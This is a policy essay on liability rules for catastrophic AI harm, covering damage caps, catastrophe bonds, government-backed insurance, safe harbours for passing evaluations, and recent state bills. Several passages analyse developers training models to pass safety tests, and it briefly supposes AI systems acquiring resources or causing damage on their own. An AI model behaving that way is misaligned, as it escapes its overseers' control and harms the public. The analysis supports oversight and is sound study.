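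### Should the law cap what an AI developer owes?

Trout proposes a version of the nuclear arrangement for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or the kind of threat, such as a biological weapon. The model's developer would be strictly liable and have to carry insurance. Victims could sue only the developer, and the law would cap damages.

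Making the developer exclusively liable reduces litigation and keeps premiums down. Otherwise, every company that built a product on the model might need insurance against the same catastrophe. Trout considers the developer best placed to prevent a catastrophe, especially as models act more independently of the people using them. But under this rule, a company that stripped the safeguards from a published model might owe nothing for the harm that followed.

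The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, takes the opposite approach. It would allow joint and several liability along the chain of companies that supply an AI product. Joint and several liability generally lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. This helps victims most when a small developer's model reaches the public through a rich company.

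Trout supports the cap partly because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, and the law could set the cap well above that level. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. He also thinks developers can usefully spend only so much on preventing rare catastrophes, so raising the cap much above $200 billion, for example, would make them do less with AI without making them more careful.

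The trillion-dollar example shows when he is right. The $2 billion safety measure cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. A firm with $100 billion in assets wouldn't take the measure with or without a $200 billion cap. It would run out of money before reaching the cap, so it would save only $0.4 billion in expected damages either way. A firm with $600 billion in assets would take the measure if there were no cap, because it would save $2.4 billion, but not with the cap, because it would save only $0.8 billion.

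The cap would also remove the richer firm's reason to build the $500 million shutdown system, which limits the harm to $200 billion, because the firm would owe $200 billion with or without it. So a cap at this level doesn't affect developers with less than $200 billion, but it weakens liability for the few that could pay more.

The argument about premiums is less convincing. An insurance policy has its own limit, so the law could require $2 billion of insurance and leave liability above that uncapped. The premium would be the same, because the insurer would never pay more than $2 billion. Trout now thinks insurers could supply at most $20 billion, so a developer that owed the full amount under a $200 billion cap would have to find at least $180 billion elsewhere.

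Weil objects to the nuclear model altogether. Under Price-Anderson, the public carries the risk above the cap. He thinks regulators at least know how to make a nuclear plant safe, and points out that nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so no regulator can write rules that would ensure safety, short of banning models above a certain capability level. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the largest losses, directly or through private insurance. In his view, the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

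Weil's objection is strong for the richest developers. If a developer can game the regulator's metric, a liability cap removes the only incentive that doesn't depend on that metric for the largest losses. But abolishing the cap wouldn't make a developer with $100 billion bear a trillion-dollar loss. Weil relies on punitive damages in near-miss cases to address losses that large, which would work only if near misses were common enough.

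### Making rival developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Friedman models this on the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails. The sums could be enormous. He notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that an AI system might help spread something worse.

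In the simplest version, the responsible developer must pay everything it owns before its rivals pay anything, so its incentive is the same as under ordinary liability. The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, shares any losses above $500 million.

The rivals' incentives change a great deal. Suppose the firm with $100 billion has four rivals that could together pay $600 billion. The $2 billion measure saves the firm only $0.4 billion in expected damages, but it saves the rivals $2.4 billion. The rivals would gain even if they paid for the measure themselves, though they would presumably rather force the firm to pay.

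Friedman expects developers to negotiate common safety practices, accept outside audits and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. Sharing these tools would benefit a company that had to pay for its competitors' disasters. Since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, he suggests an explicit exemption. Developers could also set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

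Like the members of a mutual, rivals may be good at recognising a gamed evaluation but unwilling to show one another their training records.

The rivals' money could also disappear when victims need it. A catastrophe at one developer might lead governments to shut down similar models elsewhere and investors to sell shares in every AI company. The four rivals might then be worth much less than $600 billion.

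Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each rival is, using a formula that might include its computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI. These are all surrogates for danger. Friedman warns that a safety rule based on a fixed number of parameters could miss smaller models that turn out to be dangerous, and his formula could underestimate their risk for the same reason.

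A developer might cut its share from 20 to 10 percent by building a smaller model that was just as dangerous. It would then pay half as much for catastrophes its rivals caused and have less reason to watch those rivals. But it would still have to pay for any catastrophe it caused itself until its money ran out, so gaming the formula would do less damage than gaming a safety test.

Friedman is unsure whether the responsible developer should always have to go bankrupt before its rivals pay. It might be close to an important safety discovery, or less scrupulous companies might buy its technology. If rivals pay earlier, however, the developer bears less of the loss it caused. He suggests treating their payments as loans that the developer must repay over time. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability, as he acknowledges. If courts seldom hold the first developer liable, its rivals face little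 risk of having to pay.

### Selling the risk to investors

Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI in a January 2026 essay in AI Frontiers. The insurance industry already uses such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, when the possible losses are too large for insurers to hold.

A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors such as hedge funds and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If no catastrophe happens before the bonds mature, the investors get their money back. If one does, some or all of their money goes towards paying for the damage. This part of the payment doesn't depend on the developer's finances, because the money is already set aside.

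To estimate the cost, Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Investors would want that 2 percent back, plus four to six times as much for taking on a new and uncertain risk, so the coupon would be 10 to 14 percent. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but $5 billion would cover only 0.5 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

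A $500 million bond would cost $50 million to $70 million a year, against an expected loss of $10 million. A developer with more than $100 billion in cash has little reason to buy one voluntarily. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of bond cover before licensing a developer.

Investors might also demand more than 14 percent. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably lower the price of AI shares, so investors could lose on their bonds and their shares together. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They add that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

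The bond also needs a precise rule, called a trigger, for when it pays. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds:

- A court awards damages. This is accurate but slow.
- Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set amount. This avoids disputes about whose model was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's failure over the others.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. This allows quick payment.

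The measurable event that triggers the bond is a surrogate metric for harm. The bond could pay nothing after a model caused a disaster that didn't meet the event's definition, or pay out when a model met the definition without hurting anyone. A developer also has a reason to prefer a narrow definition, because investors would accept a lower coupon on a bond that rarely pays out. The developer could then claim to have catastrophe cover even though the bond excluded many likely catastrophes.

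A court award is much harder to game, because it depends on what happened to the victims. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. This prevents mistaken payments, but victims would still get nothing from the bond if their catastrophe didn't meet the technical definition.

The bond's price is easier to game than a court-based trigger. Part of each developer's coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would rate its safety practices using independent evaluations and audits. Suppose a good rating lowered the coupon on a $500 million bond from 14 to 10 percent, saving the developer $20 million a year. If the developer could get that rating by spending either $10 million on training to the test or $60 million on real safety work, the discount would give it another reason to game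 the evaluation.

Investors could lose their money, so they have a reason to look beyond the index. Reti and Weil expect that developers would have to publish risk data and submit to outside audits before anyone bought the bonds. This would help investors who doubted a rating, but they would still depend on what auditors and developers disclosed. Few would pay for months of their own testing before buying part of a $500 million bond.

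### Making the government the insurer

The government may end up paying for a catastrophe whatever the law says. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments can't credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster, so they are already exposed to the risk. He proposes that AI developers pay for this protection in advance.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether public money should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. Tran also warns that the worst AI catastrophes could cross borders and exceed what any single state could handle. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government can ask for concessions in return, such as security measures, greater transparency or premiums, and notes that Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest profit. That profit is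 weak evidence about the cost of covering catastrophes, because no American nuclear accident has come near the cap.

The fee affects the developer's incentives more than the cover does. In the trillion-dollar example, the correct fee is $5 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent and $1 billion if it is 0.1 percent, so the $2 billion safety measure would save any developer $4 billion in fees, including the firm with only $100 billion in assets. The firm pays before anything goes wrong, so it can't avoid the fee by going bankrupt afterwards.

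A fee could even charge for the risk of human extinction, which damages awarded after the event can't do. As Trout recognises, such a fee is a corrective tax on estimated risk.

This approach depends on the estimate of risk. Trout points out that the US government charged nuclear operators fees based on each plant's power output, which gave them no reason to run their plants more safely. He would instead estimate AI risk by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. The survey would ask how likely an AI system trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster.

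To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 10 percent of the group will put the risk above 1 percent, and 20 percent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are answering honestly does best by answering honestly too.

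Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests choosing mostly independent experts as respondents, fining developers that collude, and possibly ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee.

Ignoring those answers can discard information that the independent experts lack. If a developer trained its model on the evaluation questions, its own staff would know, but the experts might not. The experts could then honestly report a low risk because they believed the evaluation score. The scoring method rewards them for saying what they think, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

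Trout also recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If the fee depended only on effective compute, a developer that took the $2 billion safety measure wouldn't lower its fee by doing so. The fee would discourage large training runs without rewarding careful ones, which is close to the fault he finds in the nuclear fees.

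For a similar reason, Weil doubts that a government could design a good tax on AI risk. Scientists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fairly easily, whichever factory emits it, but it is much harder to estimate how much a particular decision by an AI developer raises the chance of a catastrophe.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. The government takes the square root of each developer's contribution to a project, adds the roots and squares the total to get the project's budget. In the earlier example, none of five developers would pay for a $100 million discovery alone. If each contributed $4 million, the budget would be the full $100 million, with the government paying $80 million of it.

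The formula largely lets developers choose the projects, and they probably know which research would help most. But Trout expects them to contribute because the research would lower their fees. If a better evaluation score lowered the fee as much as a safer model did, developers would have a reason to fund research into raising scores, and the government would match their contributions.

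## Should meeting the regulator's metric protect a developer from lawsuits?

A good evaluation score could also reduce a developer's liability. When victims sue a developer that met the regulator's requirements, the law can treat its compliance in three ways. Compliance can be a full defence, so the victims lose. It can be evidence that the developer took care, which is the usual American rule. Or it can be irrelevant, as under strict liability. A "safe harbour" is a rule that protects firms for complying.

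The table applies these rules to the $10 billion example, where a developer can pass the evaluation by gaming it or by doing the real safety work. It assumes that the developer would otherwise be certain to pay in full.

| Effect of a pass in court | Total cost of gaming | Total cost of real work | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | $210m | $110m | Real work |
| Evidence that convinces half of juries | $110m | $85m | Real work |
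| Evidence that convinces four in five juries | $50m | $70m | Gaming |
| Full defence | $10m | $60m | Gaming |

A full defence, shown in the last row, is the same as having no liability at all. Liability was supposed to make developers answerable for harm when they game the metric, but a full defence protects those developers because they met it.

### What else a full defence removes

The effect is just as bad if the test is voluntary. A developer that stays out does the real safety work and expects a total cost of $110 million. If it joins, it can game the test for $10 million and owe nothing after a disaster, which saves it $100 million.

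A full defence would also make most of the other remedies ineffective. Insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay, so they would charge a protected developer almost nothing and have no reason to inspect its work. Courts couldn't award punitive damages in a near-miss case if the defence defeated the claim. Sharing liability among rival developers for each other's disasters would have no effect if the defence removed that liability.

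Protection from lawsuits would lead even an honest developer to do less for safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection gives firms that follow set rules less reason to go further, and could lock in current safety practices while researchers still know little about what works. Weil points out that approval, once granted, gives a company little reason to keep investing in safety. If a protected developer discovered a new danger a month after meeting the metric, fixing it would save nothing in damages.

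### The case for protection

Courts sometimes punish firms that did nothing wrong, and fear of this can keep useful products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) model this problem in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. In their model, only some firms need to take an extra precaution. After an accident, the court can see whether a firm took the precaution, but it sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed to. A regulator decides in advance which firms need the precaution, and it also makes mistakes. Firms keep only part of the value they create, and the government can't subsidise them to make up the difference.

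Suppose two AI models could each cause the $10 billion disaster. Model A has a 0.5 percent chance of causing it, whatever its developer does. Model B has a 2 percent chance, which its developer could cut to 0.5 percent by spending $50 million on extra work. Releasing either model would be worth $105 million to society before counting safety costs and harm, but some developers would earn only $5 million of that. If a developer skips the extra work and a disaster follows, the court has a 40 percent chance of misjudging whether the work was necessary.

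Model A's developer then has a 0.2 percent chance of paying damages, and model B's has a 1.2 percent chance. To make model B's developer do the $50 million of work, the court must set damages at about $4.2 billion. At that level, model A's developer expects to pay $8.3 million. If it would earn only $5 million from the model, it won't release it, and society loses $55 million (the $105 million of value minus $50 million of expected harm).

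A regulator can prevent this loss by identifying model A as safe and exempting its developer from damages, while leaving model B's developer fully liable.

The regulator will also clear some developers of model B by mistake. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that the right amount of protection depends on whether society gains from a release even without the precaution. Releasing model B without the extra work causes $200 million of expected harm and creates only $105 million of value, so a full exemption would be wrong. The law should reduce damages for cleared developers, in this case to $2.5 billion. Model A's developer would then expect to pay $5 million, which is just low enough for it to release the model. Model B's developer would expect to pay $30 million, so it wouldn't release the model if it expected to earn less than that.

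If each release were worth $250 million to society, a full exemption would be right, because even a careless release would do more good than harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think vaccines, drugs and medical instruments might meet this condition, but that airplane maintenance does not.

The reduced damages don't make model B any safer. Skipping the work exposes its developer to $30 million in expected damages, but doing the work would cost $50 million, so any developer that the regulator cleared by mistake skips it. The reduced damages only keep some of those developers out of the market.

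The same reasoning leads Schwartzstein and Shleifer to prefer negligence to strict liability. Under strict liability, damages of $3.33 billion would be enough to make model B's developer do the work. But model A's developer would expect to pay $16.7 million, twice as much as under negligence, because it would owe damages after every disaster rather than only when the court made a mistake.

### Would the argument hold for AI?

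In this model, the regulator makes mistakes at a fixed rate that firms can't affect. In practice, a developer can cause a mistake by gaming the metric. Suppose that half of 100 AI models are safe, like model A, and half are unsafe, like model B, and that the regulator misclassifies a tenth of each. It clears 45 safe models and 5 unsafe ones, so 90 percent of the models it clears are safe. If every developer of an unsafe model then trains it to pass, the regulator clears 95 models, of which only 47 percent are safe.

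In the model, a safe harbour is useful only if the regulator can distinguish the two kinds of AI system well enough. Once developers can buy a pass for $10 million, a pass reveals almost nothing about which kind the regulator has cleared. The court also needs to see whether a developer took the precaution, and a gamed score can hide that.

The argument also applies mainly to developers that earn little from a useful model. A university that gives its model away might cancel a release over $8.3 million in expected damages, but a company expecting billions of dollars in revenue wouldn't. Such a university may be too poor for damages to affect it much, though, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer leave bankruptcy out of their analysis.

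A very valuable frontier model could meet the condition for a full exemption. In the trillion-dollar example, a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe is an expected harm of $5 billion, and some models may be worth more than that to society. But meeting the condition only means that a careless release is better than no release. If the developer would release the model anyway, society gains more by keeping the developer liable for damages, because it then gets the safety work as well as the model.

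Weil doubts that liability would stop much useful innovation. He argues that if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the existing rule already gives careful developers some comfort, since they can use their compliance as evidence.

### Smaller rewards for complying

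A voluntary certification scheme has to give developers a reason to join, but it may not need to offer immunity. Suppose certification costs a $5 million fee and reduces any damages by 20 percent. A developer that does the real safety work would pay $105 million in total if it joined, compared with $110 million if it stayed out. Gaming the test instead would cost it $175 million, so the discount attracts the careful developer without making gaming worthwhile.

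If the developer is certain to pay after a disaster, the discount could be as high as two thirds before gaming the metric became cheaper. If it has an even chance of paying, the limit falls to one third. If the chance is one third or less, there is no room for a discount.

Another option is a full defence that a developer loses if victims prove it gamed the test or hid what it knew. In the running example, as under negligence, gaming would be unprofitable only if victims could prove it more than one time in four. They would struggle to do so because the developer holds the training records. Lawmakers could require a developer claiming the defence to prove that it hadn't trained on material resembling the test.

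Such a defence would also share negligence's other weakness. A careful developer would owe nothing for harm that its precautions didn't prevent, so it would still make some releases that do society more harm than good.

The regulator could also keep its findings secret until a trial. Schwartzstein and Shleifer note that a firm cleared by mistake can skip precautions without risking liability if it learns of the decision in advance. If the finding comes out only in court, the firm has to take care in case it is unfavorable. But safe firms also face more uncertainty, so fewer may enter the market. For AI, a regulator could run a second, private evaluation and seal the result. A developer might still train its model on likely questions, but it wouldn't know whether that had worked.

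### Medical devices and drugs

American medical law protects the makers of some approved products but not others. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's artery. The Supreme Court held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) barred his claims against the manufacturer. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) was brought by Diana Levine, who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court let her keep her award against the manufacturer.

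The results differed because the statutes did. Congress had forbidden states to add to the federal safety requirements for medical devices, but had passed no similar rule for prescription drugs. Schwartzstein and Shleifer wouldn't distinguish the cases this way under their theory, since they see a possible argument for protecting the makers of both kinds of product from lawsuits.

The reasoning in *Wyeth* fits AI better than the result in *Riegel*. In *Wyeth*, the Court stressed that a drug company remains responsible for its label after approval, and that Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. Like a drug company, an AI developer keeps learning about its product after the product passes a test, often faster than the regulator does.

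*Riegel* still lets patients sue a device maker under state law if it broke the FDA's requirements. This gives them some protection against a company that departs from what the regulator approved, but not against one that meets a weak requirement.

A 1995 Michigan law protected the makers of FDA-approved drugs from lawsuits unless they had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the agency's decision. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), a federal appeals court held that victims could use this exception only if the federal government itself had found fraud. Under that ruling, a company would have kept its protection if the government never discovered its deception. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and Michigan has since repealed the protection. An AI law with an exception for developers who game the metric would need to let courts decide for themselves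 whether a developer had done so.

FDA approval is also better evidence of safety than an AI evaluation. It often rests on trials in patients, where researchers can count injuries and deaths. Researchers testing whether a model could help build a weapon have to infer the danger from what the model can do, since no attack has happened yet. So even if *Riegel* is the right rule for heart devices, it is weak support for protecting AI developers.

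### What AI bills would do

American bills range from removing liability for the worst harms to adding new liability.

| Bill | Effect on liability | Main backers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Removed most of it for certified AI | Fathom | Replaced |
| California SB 813, May 2025 version | Presumed that certified developers took reasonable care | Fathom | Replaced |
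| California SB 813, final version | Leaves it in place, with audits as evidence | Fathom, OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed in September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would remove it for the largest harms | OpenAI | Returned to the Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Would add it for some harms by AI agents | Weil, who helped design it | Proposed |

### California drops its safe harbour

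The first version of California's SB 813 would have given defendants an almost complete defence. The state's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have been liable only for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

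*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, explained how far this protection would reach. Suppose a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional. It also expected certifiers to lower their standards to compete for customers.

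Supporters, including academics, argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency. Business groups and lawyers for injured consumers both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's criteria were vague and that it excluded industry from the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the defence itself. It argued that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards in court, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because of poor ones.

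Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Victims could rebut this presumption with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version similarly. The presumption would probably have changed few negligence cases, because a victim normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

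By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a bill that covers standards for auditors and includes no defence for the companies they audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September. KultureGeek's *Californie* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

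California kept the middle rule, in which compliance is evidence. The bill's signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

It is less clear how much weight courts will give that evidence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the clause's exact meaning is unclear. The clause refers to an audit having taken place, not to its result, so a developer might try to claim credit for an audit that went badly. Victims could respond by citing the auditor's findings, especially if the developer had ignored them. A developer that expects bad findings therefore has a reason to avoid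 a voluntary audit.

To discourage friendly auditing, the law lets a state-designated auditor accept payment from the company it assesses only if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Newsom also signed an order on 18 September requesting expert advice by 16 November on placing these auditors inside frontier AI companies. An auditor who could watch a model's training would be much more likely to detect gaming than one who saw only the score.

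### Illinois considers protection for the largest disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced as SB 3444, would remove liability for "critical harms", where a backstop matters most. Such a harm must cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting largely on its own that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs.

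To get the protection, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on its safety assessments. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, and it may redact trade secrets from both documents. It doesn't have to reach a particular score, so it may not need to game the evaluation.

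A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety and security requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must let the agency study the developer's models and publish information about its evaluations of released models. The bill doesn't require the models to do well on those evaluations.

The exception for recklessness would help some victims, since a developer that knew its model was dangerous and trained it to look safe might well count as reckless. But victims would have to prove this. In the running example, the threat of liability would deter gaming only if victims could expect to succeed more than one time in four.

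The $1 billion threshold also gives protected developers a financial incentive to let some disasters grow. Suppose a model acting on its own will do $2 billion of property damage unless its developer shuts it down quickly, which would limit the damage to $900 million. A protected developer would owe nothing if it let the model run, but could owe $900 million if it shut the model down. It would probably still shut the model down, since customers and governments would punish a company that didn't.

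OpenAI supported the bill. Quartz (2026) quotes it as saying that approaches like this focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems". Anthropic opposed the bill, according to Fortune (2026). The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

The two companies agreed on another Illinois bill, SB 315, which the legislature passed that month. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire outside auditors every year. The auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, and the developer must publish a summary of their findings. These audits could help victims show that a developer had departed from its own safety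 plan, if courts let the victims see more than the summary.

### Adding liability, or blocking state rules

Rhode Island's SB 358 would make a developer liable for some wrongs by an AI agent even if the agent had passed every test. Many legal wrongs depend on intent, and it is doubtful that an AI system intends anything. Weil explains that the bill would let a jury infer the state of mind it would infer if a human had acted the same way, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid paying for a fraud by arguing that its software did not intend to deceive.

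In 2025 a budget bill in the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, supported a moratorium because he feared that conflicting state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers. Weil replied that strict liability creates no such conflict, because a company doesn't have to follow different precautions in each state. He thought a moratorium would leave AI companies largely unaccountable, since Congress has a poor record of passing technology laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025.
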